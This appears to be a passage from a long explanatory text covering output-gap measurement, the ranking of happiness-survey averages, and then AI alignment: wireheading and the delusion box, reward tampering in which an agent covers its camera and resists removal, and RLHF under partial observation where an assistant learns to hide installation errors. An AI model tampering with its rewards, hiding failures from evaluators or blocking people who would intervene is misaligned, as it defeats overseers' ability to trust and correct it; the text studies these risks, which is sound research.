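actual output = potential output + output gap

and only the left-hand side is observable. Suppose an economy has grown by 3% a year for decades and then grows by only 1% a year for two years. If its potential is still growing by 3%, output is now about 4% below potential and lower interest rates would help. If potential growth has also fallen to 1%, the gap is zero and lower rates would cause inflation. The figures so far fit both accounts. A strong recovery later would favour the first, and continued slow growth would favour the second, but the central bank has to set interest rates now.

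Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much estimates of the output gap change with hindsight. They applied eight standard methods to US data from the mid-1960s to 1997. For each quarter, they calculated the gap from the figures available at the time and again from the figures available in early 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps. For five of the eight methods, the original estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, so it was often little better than chance at showing whether the economy was above or below potential.

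Statistical agencies often correct their output figures, but these corrections caused only a minor part of the revisions to output gap estimates. Most revisions came from data for later quarters, which changed the estimated trend, so more accurate statistics at the time would not have prevented them. For example, a method that fits a straight line to the logarithm of output initially put output far below trend at the low point of the 1975 recession. With the data available in 2000, the same method put the gap at that point at about zero.

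The true gap remains unknown even in hindsight. The methods still gave different estimates in 2000, though the differences were smaller than before, and two of the methods had uncertainty ranges that included zero in nearly every quarter. Orphanides and van Norden therefore treat the revisions as a minimum for the error in the original estimates. Although inflation tends to rise when output is above potential, adding it to the model didn't make the estimates more reliable, because the link between inflation and the gap was itself uncertain.

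Misleading estimates of the output gap also lead to misleading inflation forecasts. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many gap estimates made with hindsight helped predict inflation, but the estimates available at the time did much worse. An economist who tested the relationship only on revised data would overestimate how useful it is for forecasting.

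Orphanides has argued that this problem helps explain the high inflation of the 1970s in the United States. Growth slowed after 1973, but he and van Norden judged that it would not have been reasonable to build the slowdown into the trend before about 1977. Officials thought the economy had far more spare capacity than it did and kept interest rates too low. A central bank following John Taylor's 1993 rule, for example, lowers its interest rate by half a percentage point for every percentage point by which output falls short of potential, so if it overestimates the shortfall by six points, it sets its rate three points too low.

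Others blame the policy more than the estimates. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler found that before 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, typically raised interest rates by less than the rise in expected inflation, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose. Arthur Burns, its chairman for most of the 1970s, doubted that monetary policy alone could stop inflation driven by wage demands. Orphanides replied that, judged by the figures officials had at the time, their response to inflation looks strong enough, but that they relied too heavily on the output gap.

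Rising inflation was evidence that the economy had less spare capacity than officials thought. But oil prices were rising too, which could also explain the inflation. Years of high inflation eventually led officials to correct their estimates of potential output.

Central banks still estimate potential output, but they trust the figures less than they used to. The Federal Reserve's statement of its goals, revised in August 2025, says that nobody can directly measure the highest sustainable level of employment, which is closely related to potential output. It adds that employment may sometimes exceed the Fed's current estimate of that level without necessarily endangering price stability.

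*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that an inaccurate estimate can still be informative if it comes with a measure of its uncertainty. This is reasonable only if that measure is accurate. For two of the models Orphanides and van Norden examined, the revisions were larger than the models' margins of error allowed. A central bank can also rely less on the level of the gap and respond instead to its change, as some economists have proposed. The eight methods mostly agreed on whether the gap was rising or falling.

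### Comparing average happiness

Surveys often ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Governments and researchers compare the average happiness of different groups, but they observe only which of the three answers each person chose.

Suppose a survey asks two groups how happy they are. Everyone in the first group answers "middle", while half of the second group answers "low" and half answers "high". If "low" is worth 0, "high" is worth 1 and "middle" is worth m, the first group's average is m and the second's is 0.5. The first group is happier if m is 0.6 and less happy if m is 0.4. The answers show only that m is between 0 and 1, so they can't determine which group is happier, however large the survey is.

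Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that assigning a number to each of the three survey answers is not enough to compare two groups' average happiness. Each answer covers a range of feelings, so two people who both answer "very happy" may differ greatly. Unless a researcher limits how miserable anyone can be, a few people who answer "not too happy" could pull their group's average down by any amount. The answers alone would rank two groups only under conditions so strong that Bond and Lang think real surveys are unlikely ever to meet them.

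Researchers usually get round this by assuming a shape for the distribution of happiness, most often a bell curve. Suppose this gives group A a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and group B a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Group A looks happier. Now replace every person's happiness h with e^h, and do the same to the boundaries between the answers. Everyone stays in the same order and gives the same answer as before, but the average of e^h for a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

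e^(μ + σ²/2)

which is about 3.1 for group A and 3.7 for group B. Group B now looks happier, because the new scale stretches the differences at the top and B has more people there. If A had the larger spread instead, a scale that stretched the differences at the bottom could reverse the ranking. Only groups with exactly equal spreads are safe from such reversals.

Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings. One was the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, but average happiness doesn't rise as the country grows richer. Others concerned marriage, children, disability, age and the apparent decline in women's happiness. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* reports in its empirical appendix that none of the nine follows from the answers without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed or how to value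 it.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that a reversal may be possible without being plausible. Take a group in which 10% answer "low", 80% "middle" and 10% "high", and another in which the shares are 15%, 30% and 55%. Their averages are

0.10 + 0.80m and 0.55 + 0.30m

so the first group is happier only if m is above 0.9. In that case, moving from "low" to "middle" would have to add more than nine times as much happiness as moving from "middle" to "high". Kaiser and Vendrik argue from research in economics and psychology that people use such scales in a roughly even way. In a large German survey, they found that reversing the effects of standard personal characteristics was impossible or implausible in almost every case.

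This is a good defence of findings that only a very uneven scale would overturn. It doesn't help with the all-"middle" group, whose ranking changes when m moves slightly past 0.5. It also relies on evidence from outside the survey about how people use the scale.

Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer looked for more evidence within the survey by timing the answers. Response times can distinguish between people who give the same answer, because people tend to decide faster when a question is easy, and someone far above the boundary between "unhappy" and "happy" should find it easier to choose than someone close to it. Suppose 60% of people in each of two groups say they are happy. If the first group answers "happy" quickly and "unhappy" slowly, while the second group does the reverse, the first group is probably happier on average.

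In an online survey experiment, Liu and Netzer confirmed that response times varied in this way. They used the response times to test the usual assumptions about the distribution of happiness and rejected some, but found that the usual models' conclusions mostly held up. The method also has to assume that other influences on speed are similar across the groups, since otherwise response times wouldn't measure how far people are from the boundary. If one group reads faster than the other, researchers have to adjust for that, for example by timing the same people on questions unrelated to happiness.

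## Objectives defined over the world rather than over sensory input

The online Arbital article *Environmental goals* describes a robot built to put an apricot on a plate. The robot watches the room through a camera, and a person presses a button to reward it whenever they see an apricot on the plate. The person cares about the fruit, but the robot receives only pictures and rewards. Its designers could give it a goal about these inputs or about what is on the plate.

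### Two kinds of objective

An observation-based objective is a function of what the agent perceives. If o₁, …, o_t are the robot's observations up to time t, the objective gives them a value

u(o₁, …, o_t)

which might be 1 if the latest picture shows an apricot on the plate and 0 if it doesn't. A world-state objective gives a value u(s) to each state s of the world, perceived or not. The robot can't see s, so it has to average over the states it thinks possible:

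E[u(s) | h] = Σ P(s | h) u(s)

Here h is the robot's history of observations and actions, and P(s | h) is the probability the robot assigns to state s given that history.

Suppose the robot can either try to place an apricot on the plate, though it sometimes drops the fruit, or hold a photograph of an apricot in front of the camera.

| Plan | Chance that the camera shows an apricot | Chance that an apricot is on the plate |
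|---|---|---|
| Place an apricot | 90% | 90% |
| Hold up a photograph | 99% | 0% |

A robot with the observation-based objective holds up the photograph, while one with the world-state objective places the apricot, even though both have the same beliefs about what each plan would do.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, use a similar average to compare an agent's goal with its designer's. The designer's utility depends on the state of the world, so they average it over the states consistent with each history. They weight the states by the environment's true probabilities, but an agent has only its own probabilities. An agent with the right u(s) can therefore still choose badly if its estimate of s is wrong.

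The argument about the two objectives has four premises:

1. An agent that values its observations can gain by interfering with its sensors.
2. An agent that values the states in its model expects to gain nothing by doing so.
3. Observations correct the model only where they identify the state of the world.
4. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated.

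If all four are true, a world-state objective removes the agent's reason to fool its sensors, but the agent can still make mistakes it will never notice.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents that can change their own inputs. They imagine a delusion box that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. The box takes each observation from the world, alters it with a program that the agent has chosen, and passes the result to the agent. It stands for any way an agent could alter its own inputs, such as putting a photograph in front of its camera.

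Take an agent whose goal is a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation. It can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 every time. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it could get in a world with a box if it didn't use it. If it uses the box, it expects at least p per step. If it doesn't, it expects at most

p × r + (1 − p)

because the most it could get in a world without a box is 1. It will therefore use the box once p is greater than 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent will switch by the time it is 67% sure of the box. If honest work earns 0.9, it will switch by the time it is 91% sure.

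Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is to see a particular sequence of observations would also use the box, because the box can often produce the sequence sooner than the agent could by working. An agent that wants to predict its next observation would use it too, since it can make the box send monotonous observations that are easy to predict. They found one exception, an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, because constant use of the box would stop it from learning. However, a robot with that goal has no particular reason to do a task such as putting apricots on plates.

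These results are mostly informal arguments, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to know about the box. A robot that hasn't found a shortcut may behave well for a long time. Arbital describes a toy problem, untested when the article appeared, that shows why. Let E₁ be 1 when a real apricot is on the plate, and E₂ be 1 when a convincing fake, such as a painted plum, is there. During training the robot's arm can't reach the paint, so E₂ is always 0 and the reward R equals E₁. After training the arm can reach further, and the robot can also earn the reward by painting plums, which is easier.

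During training, a robot whose goal is for E₁ to be 1 does the same things as a robot whose goal is for R to be 1, and both get the same rewards. The two goals fit the training data equally well, just as prevalences of 20% and 50% fit the clinic's test results. More training of the same kind won't distinguish them. The designers could add a second signal, Q, that indicates fakes, but this works only until the robot can interfere with Q as well.

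Arbital suggests repeatedly giving the robot new ways to cheat with Q switched on, then switching Q off to see whether it has learned to leave the reward alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comments in the article that this might only teach the robot not to tamper, so it could still go wrong if somebody else interfered with the button. Yudkowsky (2016) writes in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* that when designers show an AI a strawberry, they want it to learn that a strawberry is one of the causes of the picture, not that a strawberry is a certain arrangement of pixels.

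### Valuing the states in a model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model's states. Its main example has three yes-or-no variables, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v but never r, and earns a point whenever its guess matches r. At each step r takes the value that s had one step earlier, so an agent that watches s can always guess correctly. The value of s also follows a rule, but has a 1% chance of being reversed at each step.

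The agent can also override its sensors to show whatever it likes. It could then keep guessing r from the rules for a while, but it would miss the random reversals. After 100 steps without looking, its guesses would be right only about 66% of the time. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model won't override its sensors, because it predicts that it would lose points by doing so.

A more general reason comes from the rules of probability. Let a be something the robot does to its camera that leaves the plate alone. Before the robot sees the next picture, the average of the estimates it might end up with is the same as its present estimate:

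Σ P(o | a) E[u(s) | o, a] = E[u(s) | a]

Suppose the robot is 50% sure that there is an apricot on the plate. If it holds a photograph of an apricot up to its camera, it knows that the camera will show an apricot whether or not there is one on the plate, so it remains 50% sure.

Hibbard acknowledges limits to this result. If the environment has no randomness, an agent that has learned the model no longer needs to observe anything, so it has no particular reason to keep its sensors accurate. His proof that the agent won't rewrite its own goals assumes that the environment can't alter the agent's program. He also points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading (manipulating their own rewards). For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while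 trying to dry their hair.

Yampolskiy (2013) concludes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that wireheading is still unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain level of ability. The two views are compatible if such agents can have wrong models or damaged programs, which seems likely for any agent that operates in the real world.

### Mistakes that the camera can't show

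Suppose the robot has $100 and wants as many real apricots on the plate as possible. A shop sells apricots for $2 each. A stall sells them for $1, and the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the stall's apricots are real and a 10% chance that they are all wax. It expects 50 real apricots from the shop and 90 from the stall, so it goes to the stall. If the apricots are wax, the robot has bought nothing it wanted. But the camera shows what look like 100 apricots either way, so the robot remains 90% sure that they are real.

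The robot didn't tamper with anything, and it has the right goal. It fails because the pictures can't distinguish real apricots from wax ones. If it also has a knife, it can buy one apricot from the stall and cut it open before it decides where to spend the rest. Its expected number of apricots is then

0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 49.5

or about 94, so the test is worth more than the apricot it destroys. A robot that wanted only pictures of apricots would have no reason to cut one open. This is a real advantage of world-state objectives, because they give the agent a reason to look for evidence about whatever it cares about. It doesn't help if no knife is available. (Kosoy's instrumental rewards rule out goals that no experiment could ever test, but they allow goals that this particular robot has no means of testing.)

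### Choosing the plan that looks best

An agent that compares many plans tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated, so errors in its estimates matter more than they would if they were as likely to make the chosen plan look bad as good. Suppose 100 plans all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent error that follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The plan it chooses will have an estimated value of about 2.5 on average. The overestimate grows with the number of plans.

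| Number of plans, all worth 0 | Average estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The agent is especially likely to choose plans it understands poorly. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans are familiar and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while ten are unfamiliar and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. The plan with the highest estimate will nearly always be an unfamiliar one, and its estimated value will be about 4.6.

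Searching is still worthwhile when some plans really are better than others. If the true values also follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 100 plans has an estimated value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, which is still much better than a plan chosen at random. An agent that knows both spreads can correct for the curse by halving every estimate, which makes its estimate for the winner right on average.

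To make this correction, the agent has to know how large its errors are. If it sees the outcomes, it can find out, because its chosen plans will keep turning out worse than it estimated. If the outcomes are hidden, it has to rely on its prior. Suppose it thinks its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true figure is 1. It will multiply each estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it will value the winner at about 2.8, one point too high, and nothing it sees later will correct this.

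Drug companies face the same problem when they test many compounds on a surrogate outcome and develop the one with the best result, unless they measure deaths in a later trial.

### What does the reward measure?

So far, the designers have been able to write u(s) directly into the agent. In practice, they usually train an AI system with rewards or labelled examples, and the system may have to work out what those measure. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box whose screen shows how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: the reward is the number on the screen, or it is the number in front of the camera.

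The agent can test these hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it earns 0.6 points per round by improving the world, 1,000 rounds remain, and it must give up one round's reward to run the test. Even if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%, the test is worth trying, because it has a 1% chance of gaining 0.4 points in each remaining round, or about 4 points on average. The reward does come from the camera, so the test succeeds. The agent now has a reason to leave the paper there and to stop anyone from removing it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do this, with catastrophic results for people who got in its way.

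The conclusion depends on several assumptions. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't start out strongly biased towards the goal its designers intended. In the example, an agent that gave the camera hypothesis a probability below about 0.15% wouldn't run the test. They also assume that the agent loses little by running the test, which may be false if people are watching and would switch it off.

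Perhaps the most important assumption is that the agent plans to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, and that the trained system need not have reward as its goal. For example, a dog trained with biscuits may come to like fetching sticks. This is a good reason not to assume that every trained system will try to seize its reward, but it doesn't establish which goal a system will have instead. Cohen and colleagues' argument is more convincing for systems that explicitly predict their future reward and choose actions to increase it.

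Training a system on labelled examples leads to a similar ambiguity. The online essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers an AI that learns a model of the world by prediction alone, and separately learns which states of the model count as building a bridge. The AI judges plans by the modelled situation rather than the picture, so it should reject a plan to play a video of a bridge without building one. If its model changes, it can relearn the concept from the same examples.

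But because people labelled those examples, the AI could conclude that "building a bridge" means "a situation that people recorded and labelled as building a bridge". This hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. If the labellers made mistakes in 100 of 10,000 examples, the intended concept mispredicts those 100 labels, while the rival predicts them correctly. More examples don't help, because people would have to label those too. The essay suggests asking people to judge imaginary cases, including worlds in which nobody labels anything, but the AI would have to describe those worlds in terms that people understand. The SmartVault thought experiment, about whether a guarded diamond is still in its vault, raises the same difficulty.

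### Finding diamonds in a learned model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks how designers who can describe exactly what they want would build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. The goal seems easy to define, because a diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the designers still have to find those atoms in the model that the agent has learned by itself.

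Arbital starts with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which predicts its observations with Solomonoff's mixture of programs. Its designers know what each program's output means, because they can compare it with the camera data, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. A program that predicts the camera data perfectly might simulate every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that simulation. Nobody therefore knows how to tell AIXI to maximize diamonds, although it can maximize pictures of them.

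One response is to let the agent consider only models whose parts the designers understand. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, and its utility function measures diamond by counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The agent then observes results from nuclear physics experiments. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so it settles on the simplest one that fits, which is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer.

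This agent predicts its observations accurately, so no prediction error will make it change its mind. To its designers, it no longer values any real diamond. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing the same goal. Arbital calls this adjustment utility rebinding and reports that nobody had proposed a formula for it. According to Arbital, the problem is also likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any point in its training.

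Peter de Blanc studied part of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His agent has a utility function defined on the states of an old model and then adopts a new model. De Blanc matches the states of the two models so that matched states respond to the agent's actions as similarly as possible. The agent then carries its utilities over from the old states to the new ones.

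This works well when the new model only adds detail, but similar behaviour can't settle every case. Arbital gives the example of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 diamonds count. The old utility function doesn't specify this, because its writer didn't know about neutrons. Arbital compares this with people who learn how similar a chimpanzee's brain is to a human one, and then have to decide how much chimpanzees matter.

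John Wentworth argued more broadly in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that what people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, and that an AI's model may have no corresponding variables. For example, a medieval doctor might want an AI to balance a patient's humours, the four fluids that were supposed to govern health. A modern model of the body contains nothing that behaves like the four humours. The AI could aim for the patient's health instead, which the doctor would probably welcome, but it would have to guess why the doctor wanted the humours balanced.

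*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that an AI has to connect its own goals to the concepts it shares with people, rather than only keeping track of what those people think. Otherwise, it could know exactly what its designers mean by "diamond" and use this knowledge only to predict what they will say.

### Natural latents

People do manage to learn one another's concepts, and children can often learn a word from a few examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which this is guaranteed. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

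- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows Λ.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two separate parts of the gas have the same temperature, which someone can work out from the molecules in either part. Once they know the temperature, the molecules in one part give them no further information about those in the other.

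Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first agent's latent variable Λ is natural, the second agent can work it out from its own latent variable, as long as that variable satisfies mediation. This is because a variable that satisfies mediation must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including whatever determines Λ. They also prove that only natural latents are guaranteed to be recoverable in this way. The second agent might use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Λ is certain to be recoverable only if each observation determines it.

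The conditions don't have to hold exactly. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually match, and someone who has seen the second batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

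Redundancy is hard to satisfy. The three doctors' errors were conditionally independent, so whether a patient had pneumonia satisfied mediation. But even the best doctor was right only 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty when half the patients are ill. Pneumonia would be close to a natural latent only if the hospital had something like two panels of 25 such doctors, so that it could rely on the majority view of either panel. Natural latents are therefore most useful for quantities that leave plenty of evidence in several places. They offer little help with the wax apricots or with identifying which children a bed net saved.

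Natural latents also may not exist. Two observations have an exact natural latent only if they share some value that each fully determines, and are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell note that even where natural latents exist, agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The theorem requires the agents to agree in their predictions, and near agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while another is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either agent's mind. Their predictions are close by this measure, since 50 bits is tiny compared with a million, yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire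 message and the second agent's is empty. The problem may lie more with the measure than with natural latents, because the two agents clearly expect very different things. Even so, the example shows that a human and an AI may not share concepts even when a standard measure rates their predictions as close.

The theory is still changing. A looser definition allows a natural latent to include some randomness, which makes it easier to look for in data. In 2025, the online post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that wherever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the strict kind does too. The online introduction to *Natural Latents* acknowledges an error in that proof, and a new proof followed in August 2026. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translation doesn't depend on this result, but the result affects how widely the theorem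 applies.

### Does reality correct wrong goals?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will mispredict experiments, whereas one that wants wax apricots can predict everything as well as one that wants real apricots. Learning also tends to carry over between subjects, because a reasoning flaw that causes errors in an AI's chemistry will probably cause errors in its economics too, but getting better at chemistry doesn't make an AI care more about making diamonds.

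Critics reply that training can correct behaviour as well as predictions. If a household robot throws coffee at someone who asked for a cup, its trainers will mark it down, and they can correct subtler mistakes as it improves. This is a fair objection, since feedback from trainers is also feedback from the world. But trainers can correct only what they notice, so a robot with a different goal that behaves well because it expects to benefit will get the same marks as a robot with the right goal.

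The claim about beliefs also needs a qualification. The robot that bought wax apricots had a false belief about the world, but like a wrong goal, that belief never led it to make a wrong prediction.

The robot wanted real apricots, so it was willing to sacrifice one to find out whether the stall was honest. If someone gave it a knife, or several independent tests, it would use them and correct itself. An agent with the wrong goal, however, has no such motive to correct that goal. Hibbard proves that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects to do better by its current goals. A robot that wanted wax apricots would learn to tell them from real ones, and would then buy more wax ones. Somebody else has to notice what it wants and retrain it, but a person who judges the plate by eye will reward it for wax apricots as readily as for real ones.

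## Human feedback given without seeing the whole situation

The person who rewards a robot for wax apricots judges by what they can see, as do the people whose judgements companies use to train AI systems.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An evaluator picks the better attempt from each of a set of pairs of attempts at a task. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every attempt a score. Training then adjusts the AI system so that its attempts score highly. Developers have used versions of this method to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

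The formal analysis of what happens when evaluators miss part of what the system did begins with Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They start from the standard model of an evaluator who sees everything. Write G(s) for the return of an attempt s, which is its total value to the evaluator. In a simple version of the model, the evaluator prefers s to s′ with probability

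1 / (1 + e^−(G(s) − G(s′)))

If s is better by 1 point, the evaluator chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3 points, 95% of the time. With enough comparisons, the reward model can learn the difference in value between any two attempts from how often the evaluator chooses each one. It can therefore learn G except for an added constant, which doesn't matter because it changes every attempt's score by the same amount.

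### Training on how good things look

Suppose an AI assistant installs software, and the evaluator reads only a log that shows error messages and nothing else. The assistant can redirect the errors so that they never reach the log. A success is worth 1 and a failure −1. When the log is quiet, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the errors. The evaluator therefore values a quiet log at

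0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

The software is equally broken whether a failure is hidden or visible, so both failures are worth −1. The evaluator values the visible failure correctly but thinks the hidden one is worth 0.6. By the formula above, the evaluator will prefer the hidden failure about 83% of the time.

In general, write O(s) for what the evaluator sees when s happens, and B(s′ | o) for the probability they give to s′ when they see o. They compare attempts by their average value under this belief. But the reward model's designers assume that the evaluator saw the attempts themselves, so it learns

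G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

instead of G(s), again apart from a constant. This is how good an attempt looks. The reward model can predict every choice the evaluator makes, so no prediction error will reveal the mistake.

Now give the assistant two ways to install the software.

| | Chance of success | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick installation, errors hidden | 40% | −0.2 | 0.60 |
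| Careful installation, errors shown | 90% | 0.8 | 0.44 |

Training favours the quick installation. The careful installation would also look worth 0.6 if its errors were hidden, so an assistant that hides errors has no reason to be careful.

The evaluator's belief may have been reasonable at first. If, before training, 80% of quiet logs came from successes, then 0.6 was correct on average. Training changed the assistant's behavior, but the evaluator kept the old belief. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly. Such an evaluator would value a quiet log from the quick installation at −0.2, but, already knowing that much, would have little need for the log.

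### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate an attempt. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero when there is no excess. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to compare a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, with a reference policy.

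- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it looks better.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and it is actually worse.

In their main example, an assistant has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on a graphics card. Success adds 10 points. Failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides it, because the user would rather know. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, either the assistant stopped after the drivers or it failed and hid the errors. The table shows what happens for two combinations of the chance of success and how strongly the evaluator suspects a hidden failure when CUDA is missing from the log.

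| | Stop | Install, errors shown | Install, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success 50%, suspicion 50%: true value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Success 50%, suspicion 50%: how good it looks | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Success 10%, suspicion 90%: true value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Success 10%, suspicion 90%: how good it looks | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The agent would learn to leave errors visible only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that seeing no error meant a failure had been hidden.

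More suspicion doesn't help in the second case. The best choice is to stop, but a suspicious evaluator takes silence as a sign of failure. Training therefore selects an installation that fails nine times in ten, because its log at least shows that the assistant hid nothing. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The adviser is better informed, but planning would have been a better use of some of that time.

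At least one of the two failures provably occurs when three conditions hold: what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, the truly best policy is not also the best-looking one, and the best-looking policy is not also truly best. The proof uses the fact that, averaged over a policy's attempts, how good it looks minus how good it is equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the best-looking policy. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher than the truly best policy's, or its underestimation error lower.

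The theorem doesn't show how bad the result will be. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate it as a limit on the loss. The best-looking policy can lose no more true value than it gains from the evaluator's mistakes. With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors gains 1.5 points from those mistakes and loses half a point of true value.

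"Deceptive" is a strong word here, since the definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything. A program that has no representation of its evaluators still counts as deceptive if training has selected it for leaving them with false beliefs. That seems a reasonable use of the word for a trainer who wants to know whether the logs can be trusted, but meeting the definition is not evidence that the assistant plans to deceive.

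### What feedback leaves open when beliefs are known

Part of the trouble is that the reward model's designers wrongly assumed the evaluator saw everything. Suppose they knew B exactly and corrected for it. In the first example, the evaluator's choices would tell them that

0.8 × G(success) + 0.2 × G(hidden failure) = 0.6

This is true if a success is worth 1 and a hidden failure −1, and also if a success is worth 0.5 and a hidden failure 1. Both sets of values lead to the same choices, even though the assistant should try to fail under the second.

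Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains open. A return function fits the feedback if and only if it has the form

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two requirements. The evaluator's average of G′ must be zero for everything they might see, and G′ must be a sum of values attached to the individual states the system passes through. In symbols, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ turns values of states into returns. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback identifies the return function up to a constant.

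Some extra knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If the designers know that a failure is equally bad whether or not the log shows it, they can compare a quiet log with a visible failure. The evaluator's choices imply that the quiet log scores 1.6 points higher. That gap must be 80% of the difference between success and failure, so the full difference is 2 points.

The CUDA example remains ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The feedback therefore reveals only an average of the values of these two outcomes. A return function can still fit this feedback if it gives an enormous value to succeeding with errors suppressed, as long as it gives a low enough value to succeeding normally.

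In a second example, the designers can resolve the ambiguity. The assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records a NumPy failure but not a success, so if the log doesn't mention NumPy, the assistant either stopped after installing Python or installed NumPy successfully. The designers can work out from other logs how much better it is to stop than to fail when nothing has been installed, and how good it is to fail after installing Python. Adding the two gives the value of stopping after installing Python. The designers also know how likely the evaluator thinks each explanation is, so they can then work out the value of an unreported success.

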